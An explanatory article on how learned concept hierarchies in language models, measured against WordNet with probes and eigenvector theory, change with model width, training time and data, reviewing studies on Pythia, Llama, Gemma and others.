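# How the structure of learned concept hierarchies changes with model scale

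## What a concept hierarchy is and how it is measured inside a model

A concept hierarchy, or taxonomy, is a tree or graph of concepts in which every link means "is a kind of" or "is part of". Biologists, librarians and dictionary makers draw such hierarchies by hand. Neural networks trained on text or images develop something similar, although nobody programs it in. In a language model, for example, the numbers that represent "bird" are regularly related to the numbers that represent "animal". Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, try to read this structure. They have mostly studied open models, many of them small by current standards, so they need to know how the structure changes as models grow.

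The running example is a small taxonomy from *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026). Organism is at the top, with plant and animal below it. Flower and tree are under plant, and bird and fish are under animal. Animal is the parent of bird, bird is a child of animal, and organism is an ancestor of bird. The distance between two concepts is the number of links on the path between them, so bird is 1 from animal, 2 from fish, 3 from plant and 4 from flower.

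The relation "is a kind of" has two properties that later experiments test. It is asymmetric, since every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird. It is also transitive, since a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism, so a bird is an organism. "Part of" is asymmetric but not transitive, according to *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). Link counts don't capture asymmetry. Bird and animal are one link apart in either direction, so a measure that uses only distances cannot distinguish a parent from its child.

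### The reference taxonomy

Researchers need a reference hierarchy to judge whether a model's hierarchy is accurate. They usually choose WordNet, a hand-built English dictionary graph that links each sense of a noun to broader and narrower senses. Nava and Wyart use it as their "operational definition" of semantic hierarchy.

WordNet has to be trimmed before it can stand in for a concept hierarchy, because a noun can have several parents and the graph is therefore not a tree. Nava and Wyart pick the parents that make the tree as deep as possible, drop ambiguous words, keep only words that their test model doesn't split into pieces, and close the gaps this leaves. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) uses a different selection of 35,352 sets of words and counts links along the noun graph. Two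 scores measured against WordNet may therefore be based on rather different versions of it.

Some papers use reference hierarchies other than WordNet. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) takes places from a standard list of country and region codes, persons and organisations from the public database Wikidata, and research topics from a classification of scholarly papers. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) uses mathematics, where one structure falls under another exactly when every instance of the first is an instance of the second. Definitions settle these mathematical links, while WordNet's links record the decisions of lexicographers, and other careful people would have drawn some of them differently.

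A model may also use a category that no dictionary lists. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, allows for concepts that have no natural human description. A low score against WordNet can therefore mean that the model's taxonomy is poor, or only that it differs from WordNet's.

### From text to vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

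new vector = old vector + attention update + perceptron update

The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the perceptron part transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, or representation, and its number of coordinates is the model's width. Gemma 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, has a width of 2,048.

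After the last layer the model has to name the next token. For this it keeps one fixed vector per token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector. It takes the inner product of the final activation with every unembedding vector (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add up) and converts the results into probabilities:

P(next token y | text x) = softmax(activation(x) · unembedding(y))

A researcher can thus look for a taxonomy in either the unembedding vectors or the activations. Unembedding vectors are convenient because each token has exactly one, which doesn't depend on the sentence, but they leave out any concept whose name takes several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Activations cover all concepts but change with the layer and the sentence. Results from one may not hold for the other. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the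 theory predicting linear structure applies only to the last layer, but in experiments the clearest linear structure keeps appearing in the middle layers.

### Concepts as directions

Most of the tools in this field rely on the hypothesis in that survey's title, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". If "animal" has a direction φ, then φ · h measures how strongly an activation h expresses that concept, and adding φ to h should make the model's output more animal-like. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues call the hypothesis an "informal idea" and try to make it precise for categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite.

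The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a network uses, is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version covers only some concepts, which makes it nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset, because results can depend on these choices. In one of their examples, probes on a small network trained on the board game Othello distinguished black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 99% when distinguishing "my stone" from "yours". The network did represent the board linearly, but researchers had first tested for the wrong concept.

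The same survey separates two claims that papers often conflate: that a concept can be read from an activation, and that the model uses it to produce output. Researchers test the first with a probe, which is a set of weights for reading the concept, and the second with a steering vector, which is a displacement added to the activation. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that they behave differently under a change of coordinates. If one axis is multiplied by ten, a steering vector's entry on that axis grows tenfold, while a probe's weight there has to shrink tenfold to give the same reading.

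Researchers also compute "concept vectors" in different ways, which can give different vectors for the same word. Gangloff averages the activations on texts about a concept and subtracts the average over all concepts. Sakata and colleagues fit a linear map from child to parent and apply it in reverse. Park and colleagues work from unembedding vectors.

### Three meanings of "better with scale"

The claim that concept hierarchies improve as models grow can mean three things. The hierarchy may agree more closely with a reference taxonomy (accuracy). It may become easier to read with a linear probe and to change with a steering vector (linear access). Or the model's categories may become more like people's, with similarly fuzzy boundaries and the same typical examples (likeness to human judgement).

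The hierarchy measured inside a model can differ from the one its answers reflect, and from the reference hierarchy. A model might answer every question about birds and fish correctly but store the answers in a curved arrangement that linear tools miss. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the directions that Sakata and colleagues extracted put dolphin correctly among the cetaceans but then under fish instead of mammal, which is an error against the reference. Testing whether people's intuitive groupings lean the same way would require data from people.

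### Measures and their chance levels

Spearman's rank correlation suits distances because it compares only their order. The four distances from bird were 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the matching distances between activations are 0.8, 1.1, 5.0 and 5.2, the values differ but their order is the same, so the correlation is 1. Unrelated orderings give a value near 0, and a reversed ordering gives −1.

Orhan and colleagues fit a structural probe instead of comparing raw activations directly. The probe is a matrix B that projects activations into 200 dimensions, so that the squared distance ‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖² between two words is as close as possible to their distance in WordNet. They then compute the rank correlation on words left out of the fitting. Because a flexible enough probe will find some order in almost any vectors, they repeat the procedure on an untrained network. In their parallel test on speech sounds,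 a trained speech model scored 0.75 and an untrained one 0.2, so the baseline was 0.2 rather than 0. Overlapping names can also inflate the score. For example, "dog" and "hunting dog" are neighbours in WordNet, but a model could place them together merely because they share a word.

Probe accuracy is the share of unseen cases that a linear probe gets right. Guessing yields 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no question and 1/K with K equally common answers, but it is too lenient a baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned random labels to words and trained the same probe on those. Because the labels are random, any success comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. In one of their comparisons, a layer of ELMo, an early language model, matched a random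 representation on accuracy but had clearly higher selectivity.

Probes can give misleading results on taxonomies. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe on BERT, another early language model, to decide whether one word names a kind of another. Accuracy stayed below 0.60 when neither word had appeared in the probe's training data, but passed 0.90 when the narrower word had. A probe can also learn that "animal" is a general word and "bird" a specific one without connecting the two. Sakata and colleagues checked for this shortcut by shuffling the correct parents among concepts of the same domain and depth. Across their four models, accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018, which rules the shortcut out.

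AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so it needs no cut-off between yes and no. For example, a direction for "animal" might assign scores to bird, fish, flower and tree. These form four pairs of one animal and one plant, and if the animal scores higher in three of them, the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an average AUC of 0.5, however rare the positives are. Shortcuts can inflate this measure as well. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict from a model's intermediate states whether it would answer correctly, and a probe might have done this just by detecting each state's position in the text. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, retrained the probes, and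 subtracted the new AUC from the old. On average, the difference was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, at 0.284, in Llama 3.1 8B. In a taxonomy, the corresponding shortcut is a concept's depth.

The cosine between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of width d have a cosine of typical size 1/√d, positive or negative. Gangloff gives about 0.017 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.014 for one with 32 billion, in line with their widths of 3,584 and 5,120. Nearly all pairs of unrelated vectors are therefore almost at right angles, so a cosine close to 0 is weak evidence for any particular relationship, including the claim that a parent concept is orthogonal to what distinguishes its child. A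 useful control for that claim is to substitute the wrong parent. Stretching the axes by different amounts also changes cosines, so studies that rescale the axes first measure slightly different angles from studies that don't.

Steering tests whether a model uses a concept vector, rather than whether the concept can be read from its activations. The researcher adds a multiple of the vector to an activation, h + αv, and checks whether the output shifts as predicted. Sakata and colleagues give a model the words "Paris is part of", subtract the vector for France and add the one for Germany. They count a success when the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France. Any large change to an activation disturbs the output, so the control is a random vector of the same length. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted directions succeeded in 56% of cases and the random ones in 0.14%. A success shows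 that the direction influences the output, but not by what mechanism, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that works on one task or model may fail on the next.

To compare a model with people, researchers also use rank correlation, but with human ratings in place of WordNet distances. The ratings are often of typicality. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shuffling the ratings among the items gives the correlation expected by chance.

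### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" can refer to parameters, width, data or training time. Parameters are all the numbers a model learns, and how many there are depends on the width and the number of layers, among other design choices. In the standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the perceptron. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Data means how many tokens a model trains on and which ones. Training time is the number of updates, and researchers can follow it within one model by testing saved checkpoints.

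The distinction matters because the proposed cause differs between explanations. It is width in arguments about room for more directions and data in arguments about rare words.

Few comparisons between models change only one quantity at a time. The Pythia models come closest, since their developers trained all sizes on the same English text. Orhan and colleagues test Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and use checkpoints to track training time separately, but width and the number of layers still grow together. Above 1.4 billion parameters, they switch to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A different developer trained these on different data, so differences between the Pythia and Llama 2 results can't be attributed to size alone.

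Most other studies use whatever models companies have released. Sakata and colleagues use two sizes from each of two families: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which belong to different releases, and Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 8 and 14 billion. Gangloff mainly compares two distilled models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained further on the outputs of a stronger model. The smaller one started from a base model specialised in mathematics and the larger one from a general base model, so differences in their mathematical concepts may not be due to size alone. Gangloff reduces this problem in some tests by adding the smaller model's base version and a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

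More training data alone could produce what looks like an effect of model size. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on two models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Relations had a linear form when their words often occurred together in the training text, as with country and capital, but not when their words occurred together less often, as with company and chief executive. If a larger model has also trained on more text, more of its parent and child words will have occurred together often enough for their relation to take a linear form, and its taxonomy may become easier to read for that reason rather than because of the added parameters.

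The measuring tools also get larger as models do. Orhan and colleagues' matrix B has 200 columns and one row per coordinate of the activation. It therefore has about 102,000 adjustable numbers on the smallest Pythia model, whose width is 512, and four times as many on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Because an untrained model's score can also rise with size, a trend across sizes is only convincing if researchers run the untrained control at each size.

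## How word statistics produce a hierarchy, and why wider models should hold finer levels

Words for related things tend to appear near each other in text. In Wikipedia, a concept and its parent, such as "bird" and "animal", typically occur together almost twice as often as chance predicts, while concepts four links apart, such as "bird" and "flower", do so barely more often than chance. Nava and Wyart argue that this pattern is enough to produce a taxonomy in a model's word vectors, with no special mechanism for hierarchy. In their theory, the taxonomy's divisions also have a fixed order of importance, from broad to narrow, and a model with few dimensions keeps only the broadest ones.

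### From co-occurrence to eigenvectors

The theory starts from a matrix M* with one row and one column per word. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j close together in text. Then

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry for two words is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never occur together. It can't exceed 2.

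This matrix determines the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) solves a close approximation of word2vec exactly. In the solution, the word vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A model of width d keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each one supplies one coordinate of a word's vector, equal to the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. The model therefore lacks any distinction that depends on the eigenvectors it drops.

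Nava and Wyart add an assumption about language, which is that M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the WordNet distance between the two words, and that it is positive and falls as the distance grows. They tested this on English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The average entry fell roughly exponentially with distance d:

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d)

When the curve is converted back into frequencies, words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio falls to 1.18 at two links, 1.05 at three and 1.01 at four. The decline remained when the researchers compared only pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth, which suggests that distance is not just a stand-in for how specific that ancestor is. Individual pairs scatter around the average, and the theory initially ignores that scatter.

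Two theorems follow for trees in which every concept above the bottom level has two children. (Versions of both hold for any fixed number of children.) The first describes the shape of the eigenvectors. Swapping bird and fish, or any other two sibling branches, changes no distance in the tree, so it leaves M* unchanged. Because of this symmetry, one can choose the eigenvectors so that each either gives the same value to all words at the same depth, or contrasts the two branches below a single concept and is zero everywhere else.

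The other theorem orders the patterns by eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern in which every word has a positive entry. Among the contrasts between branches, the leading eigenvalue for a taller subtree is at least as large as the one for a shorter subtree. This is because the matrix for the shorter contrast is a corner block of the matrix for the taller one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. The split at the top of the tree therefore comes before the splits below it.

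### The organism tree, worked through

The seven-word tree from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. The fitted curve gives 1.967 for a word paired with itself, and 0.572, 0.166, 0.048 and 0.014 for words one, two, three and four links apart.

The pattern with +1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the other five words is an eigenvector of M*. When M* multiplies it, each of the other words stays at 0, because that word is equally far from bird and fish and their contributions cancel. Bird gets f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and fish gets −1.80. The whole pattern is therefore scaled by 1.80, which is its eigenvalue. The pattern that contrasts flower with tree is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, for the same reason.

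The contrast between plants and animals appears at two levels, as plant minus animal and as flower and tree minus bird and fish. With both patterns scaled to length 1, M* acts on them as a two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries 1.80 and 2.11 and off-diagonal entries 0.74. Its eigenvalues are 2.71 and 1.20. In the eigenvector for 2.71, plant, flower and tree have one sign, and animal, bird and fish have the other. This split has a larger eigenvalue than bird against fish because more words contribute to it.

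The last three eigenvalues belong to patterns that depend only on depth. The complete list is as follows.

| Eigenvalue | Positive entries | Negative entries | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven words | none | none between branches |
| 2.71 | plant, flower, tree | animal, bird, fish | plants from animals |
| 1.80 | bird | fish | birds from fish |
| 1.80 | flower | tree | flowers from trees |
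| 1.73 | organism, and weakly plant and animal | flower, tree, bird, fish | general words from specific ones |
| 1.20 | plant, bird, fish | animal, flower, tree | parents from their own children |
| 1.06 | organism, flower, tree, bird, fish | plant, animal | the middle level from the other two |

Suppose a model keeps only two dimensions. Flower and tree are then both at (0.53, 0.64), and bird and fish are both at (0.53, −0.64). The model separates plants from animals, but no probe could tell bird from fish or flower from tree. With four dimensions, bird moves to 0.95 and fish to −0.95 on a new axis, and flower and tree separate on another, so the model represents every split in the hierarchy.

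The distances are still slightly wrong. In four dimensions, bird is 1.90 from fish but only 1.85 from flower, although it is more closely related to fish. The order becomes correct only when the model keeps the sixth dimension, which increases the distance between bird and flower to 1.98. A linear probe could separate bird from fish perfectly in a model whose distances still don't match WordNet, so probe accuracy and the match with WordNet may improve at different widths.

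The example also suggests how much width each level needs. A two-way tree with L levels below the root has 2ᴸ − 1 splits. A model needs one dimension for each split and one for the all-positive pattern, so it needs at least 2ᴸ dimensions, which is four for this tree and eight for a tree one level deeper. Each further level doubles the width needed, so if this carried over to real vocabularies, doubling a model's width from 2,048 to 4,096 would add only about one level of a two-way tree. But real taxonomies branch irregularly, and other regularities, such as gender or the order of the months, take up some of the same dimensions.

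### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

For the test on real vectors, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 words. They built word2vec-style vectors with 2,048 dimensions, to match the width of Gemma 2B, and compared both these and Gemma's unembedding vectors with the theory. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, each with three levels below the root. Only 21 root words, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough descendants, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each.

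The test measures how closely the space spanned by the k most important directions among a tree's actual vectors matches the space spanned by the k directions the theory predicts. A score of 1 means the two spaces coincide, and random spaces score k/15 on average. The researchers compared whole spaces because individual directions are partly arbitrary. For example, bird–fish and flower–tree have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two patterns is an equally valid eigenvector.

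They used two controls. One reassigned vectors at random across the vocabulary. The stricter one kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled them among its positions, so that only the arrangement was wrong. Word2vec and Gemma scored above both controls. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most of them still scored above the stricter control. A different formula for the decline with distance gave similar results. The same co-occurrence model also reproduces Park and colleagues' finding that the difference between a child's concept vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector.

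The agreement was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B (about one billion parameters), where activations scored above the controls but well below the unembedding vectors. This matters because interpretability researchers mostly work with activations.

These tests also can't show the effect of width, because the word2vec vectors, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B all have 2,048 dimensions. The closest the researchers came to comparing widths was cutting M* itself down to various numbers of eigenvectors. Similarity still fell with WordNet distance each time, so the general pattern holds in narrower vectors, but they didn't measure which levels of the taxonomy were lost.

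Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) present a related theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* and test more directly what extra dimensions add, although for time rather than taxonomy. They used linear probes to read the year from word vectors for historical years, and each further eigenvector they gave the probe made its estimates more precise. They also deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, and at moderate widths the months kept their circular arrangement. Many other words vary with the seasons, and these were enough to preserve the arrangement. If taxonomies behave similarly, the broad divisions should be the most robust, since they draw on the most words.

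### Training time and the order of learning

The same order appears during training in an older theory. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as "can fly". The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies the input by two weight matrices in succession, so it is simple enough to solve exactly.

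What the network learns depends on the correlations between items and properties, which one can break down into separate distinctions. Each has a strength s, its singular value, which plays the role that the eigenvalue plays for M*. Animal against plant is stronger than bird against fish because it accounts for more of the data. Starting from very small weights, the network needs the following time to learn a distinction to within a small error ε:

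t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

Here τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. With ε = 0.01, a distinction of strength 2 takes 2.65τ to learn and one of strength 1 takes 4.61τ. The stronger distinction is learned sooner because each matrix's update is multiplied by the current weights of the other. While both matrices' weights are small, they barely change. As they grow, their updates get larger, and this speeds up learning sooner for strong distinctions. A network with a single matrix lacks this feedback. Its learning time is τ · ln(s/ε), which gives 5.30τ and 4.61τ for the same two strengths, so it learns both at about the same time.

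During this delay, when the network can separate animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly strengthens, because some animals fly. The prediction weakens again once the network learns to tell birds from fish. An undertrained model should therefore over-generalise within broad categories instead of making errors at random.

Researchers have found a similar order in small language models, although these are not linear. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained a transformer on an artificial language whose word classes were nested three levels deep. The broadest classes had formed clusters by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. These classes were defined by word order alone, so they are more like grammatical classes, such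 as nouns and verbs, than categories of meaning, such as birds and fish. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model trained on natural text, and found that behaviour common to a whole class of words appeared earlier than behaviour specific to single words.

In their 2025 solution for word2vec-like models, Karkada and colleagues showed that such a model learns one group of directions at a time, adding dimensions until its capacity is full. A short training run should therefore have much the same effect as a narrow model, since both leave out the directions that would be learned last.

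### Data and the weakest detectable pattern

More data helps because noise hides weak correlations in a small sample. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, worked out how much data a model needs to learn each level of an artificial grammar. In this grammar, a hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each expands into two more, and so on down to the visible tokens. Every symbol has m interchangeable expansions. The higher up two tokens' common ancestor is, the weaker their correlation. A training set of P examples reveals only correlations above a noise level proportional to 1/√P.

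The number of training examples needed for level ℓ grows as m^(2ℓ−1). In one experiment, with 32 symbols per level and m = 8, the thresholds are about 340 examples for the lowest level, 22,000 for the next and 1.4 million for the third, increasing 64-fold per level. Transformers trained on this data improved in steps, roughly at the predicted training set sizes. Convolutional networks, which are more common in image processing, also began to encode the hidden symbols in their internal representations at the predicted sizes. Tests on Shakespeare and Wikipedia supported the more general claim that models can use correlations over longer stretches of text as their training data grows.

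This evidence bears only indirectly on taxonomies. The grammar's tree describes how small units combine into larger ones, and the network learns it from the bottom up, whereas the theory for "is a kind of" relations starts at the top. In both cases, though, the amount of data determines the weakest pattern a model can detect.

In a taxonomy the weakest patterns are mostly the fine ones. Nava and Wyart analyse noise using the standard result that an eigenvector is stable as long as the noise is small compared with the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest different one. In the organism tree, this gap is 0.76 for plant against animal but only 0.07 for bird against fish, because the eigenvalue for the contrast between general and specific words is only slightly smaller. The guarantee for the fine split therefore fails at about a tenth of the noise that the guarantee for the coarse split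 can withstand. Since sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, restoring the guarantee would take roughly a hundred times as much text. This is a rough estimate from one small tree, but it suggests that data could be the tighter limit for fine categories, especially as many of them have rare names.

Some categories may be unlearnable at any width. Saxe and colleagues derived a threshold for learning a category whose members have certain features more often than other items do. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a signal as strong as the noise, their linear network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 features. A category of 20 items that share 40 features falls below the threshold, so the network doesn't learn it.

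### What this predicts for larger models, and where it could fail

Together these theories predict that greater width, longer training and more data should each add finer levels to a model's taxonomy. Broad divisions should appear even in small models and change little with size, while most of the improvement should come near the bottom of the tree. An average score over all levels could hide this difference between levels. The theories also imply that increasing only one of the three eventually stops helping because another becomes the limit. For example, a wider model gains nothing from its extra dimensions if its training text is too short to reveal the remaining distinctions.

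The width prediction is based on a theory of fixed word vectors like those of word2vec. Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words, and they say that extending the theory to the training of transformers remains an open challenge. A word such as "crane" belongs in two places in the taxonomy, and a language model has to choose between them from context. Wide models might use much of their extra capacity for making that choice.

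Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, bring this analysis closer to language models. They replace the word-by-word matrix with one that records which words can follow which contexts, and show that the model again learns the strongest components first. In their small example, combining more components narrows a category from animal to mammal to feline. But their analysis treats the vector for each context as freely adjustable and assumes a width at least as large as the vocabulary. Gemma 2B's vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens, is more than a hundred times its width, so their result doesn't establish what a model of realistic width leaves out.

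Whether learning proceeds from coarse to fine also depends on the data. People usually learn and use names at a middle level first, such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues show that a middle level can have the largest singular value, and so be learned first, if the categories at that level differ enough from each other. Nava and Wyart exclude this case by assuming that similarity is always positive.

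The most direct challenge comes from an experiment that trained models of different sizes on the same new data. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, and mixed sentences about their properties into the continued training of existing models. The sentences implied the tree only through the properties that entities shared. After training, a clustering method recovered the tree perfectly from the activations of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and almost perfectly from those of Pythia 160M.

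The researchers then tested whether the models used the tree to generalise. They taught a model a new property of one entity and measured how much more likely it became to attribute that property, rather than properties of more distant entities, to the entity's closest relative. Models that had trained longer on ordinary text before being trained on the taxonomy generalised better, which fits the prediction about training time. Larger models did worse, as the advantage for close relatives shrank with size in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and between the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion.

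Sobotka and colleagues think this probably happens because larger models memorise each fact separately and so have less need for categories. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster. The experiment shows that extra parameters can weaken a model's use of a taxonomy when the data stay the same. It doesn't refute the width prediction, because a tree with eight entities needs only about eight dimensions and even the smallest Pythia model has 512. It also didn't measure how accurate the tree in the activations was at each size.

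With natural training data, the effect of size may go the other way. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn categories from their pretraining text, found that large models, but not small ones, learned a category better when its name and features occurred together more often than chance. This is a correlation across very mixed data, so it can't establish that size is the cause. If it holds up, larger models depend more on the co-occurrence statistics from which Nava and Wyart derive the hierarchy.

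## WordNet distances in models from 70 million to 13 billion parameters

If larger models have taxonomies with finer levels, the distances between their word vectors should match WordNet's distances more closely. Orhan and colleagues tested this on seven text models. The match improved steadily from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and was better still at 7 billion, but did not improve between 7 and 13 billion.

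Earlier probes for WordNet structure mostly used BERT, so they reveal little about the effect of model size. Cao and colleagues describe one by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), which predicted WordNet depths and distances from only about twenty dimensions of BERT's activations, but the words had to occur in the same sentence.

### The word list and the probe

Orhan and colleagues used only nouns, because a probe could otherwise score well just by telling nouns from verbs. Ambiguity was a bigger problem, because the models received each word without a sentence to show which sense was meant, and WordNet lists 15 senses of "time", for example. The researchers therefore matched each sense with the word most specific to it and dropped 9,593 narrow senses whose words were still ambiguous. They also kept only words that occur in a collection of recorded audiobooks, so they could test speech models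 on the same list. This left 35,352 items.

The probe is the 200-dimensional matrix B from the first section, which the researchers fitted by minimising the sum of its absolute errors over pairs of training words. The score is again the rank correlation with WordNet distances on unseen words.

The researchers put about 20% of every category into the test set, so the probe was trained on many close relatives of each test word, but not on the word itself. The score measures how well the probe places new words on branches included in its training, which is easier than placing a whole new branch.

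### Scores by size

These are the scores at each model's best layer, along with the models' published dimensions.

| Model | Width | Layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 6 | 0.118 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 12 | 0.166 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 24 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 24 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 0.415 |

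(The table in the study labels these as Pearson correlations, while its methods section specifies Spearman's. For scores like these the two usually differ little.)

Between any two neighbouring sizes, the Pythia score rises by about 0.04 per doubling of the parameters. Width and the number of layers mostly grow together, but two pairs of models differ in only one of them. From 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the width doubles while the number of layers stays at 24, and the score rises by 0.07. From 1 to 1.4 billion, the width stays the same while the number of layers rises from 16 to 24, and the score rises by 0.02. Extra layers therefore seem to help as well, which width alone would not explain. However, this gain is small and comes from a single pair of models.

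The result doesn't depend on the exact distances in WordNet. The researchers also fitted a probe trained only to place each word closer to its direct WordNet neighbours than to other words. Larger models did better on this measure too.

In every model the score was highest in the middle layers. Models therefore need several layers, not just the input vectors, to organize related nouns. Nava and Wyart found a weaker taxonomy in the middle layers than in the unembedding vectors, but they compared the activations directly, whereas a fitted probe can filter out directions unrelated to taxonomy. When Orhan and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 2 13B, they saw many small clusters in no clear order before projection and clusters that followed the WordNet tree after it.

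Larger models don't always have more tree-like activations. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens fit some tree, without comparing them to a reference taxonomy. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model had slightly less tree-like activations than a smaller one on mathematics and programming problems, and slightly more tree-like activations on two sets of ordinary-language questions. Parameter count alone was a weak predictor of how tree-like they were.

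### Speech models and shared names

The same test on speech models shows how much of a score can come from something other than meaning. The models were versions of Wav2vec 2.0, which learns from raw audio, and they received the words as synthetic speech. Those trained on English scored 0.08 at 30 million parameters, 0.104 at 94 million and 0.147 at 315 million, which looks like another steady improvement with size.

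But a model with 315 million parameters trained only on French scored 0.126. It could hardly have learned what the English words meant, but it could detect overlapping names, such as "dog" and "hunting dog". Models trained on music or environmental sounds scored between 0.044 and 0.080. Orhan and colleagues conclude that most of the speech models' score comes from acoustic cues. The English-trained model did learn some meaning, since it grouped 167 of the 187 largest categories better than a control model.

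The smallest Pythia model scored 0.118, lower than the French speech model. A text model doesn't process sound, but it can detect that two names share a token, so shared tokens could account for much of the score at the bottom of the size range. They are less likely to explain the whole rise to 0.29 or 0.42, although the study doesn't report the text scores without multi-word names that would settle this. The untrained network in the study's layer-by-layer comparison is also a speech model, so it is a poor guide to how an untrained Pythia or Llama model would score.

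### Growth during training

The Pythia score also rose during training. The speech models improved sooner but then levelled off, as expected if they had learned little beyond what can be inferred from sound.

Orhan and colleagues found that a WordNet category's size did not predict when the category became recognisable from a word's nearest neighbours. For example, primates, rodents and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs separated from cats within the carnivores. This result seems to contradict the theory that models learn broad categories before narrow ones.

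This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. The learning curves seem to come from the speech model with 94 million parameters, whose categories partly reflect sound. In the theory, distinctions are also ordered by their strength in the training data, and the number of words in a category is only a rough measure of that strength. The same analysis on Pythia checkpoints would be a fairer test.

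### Does the score level off?

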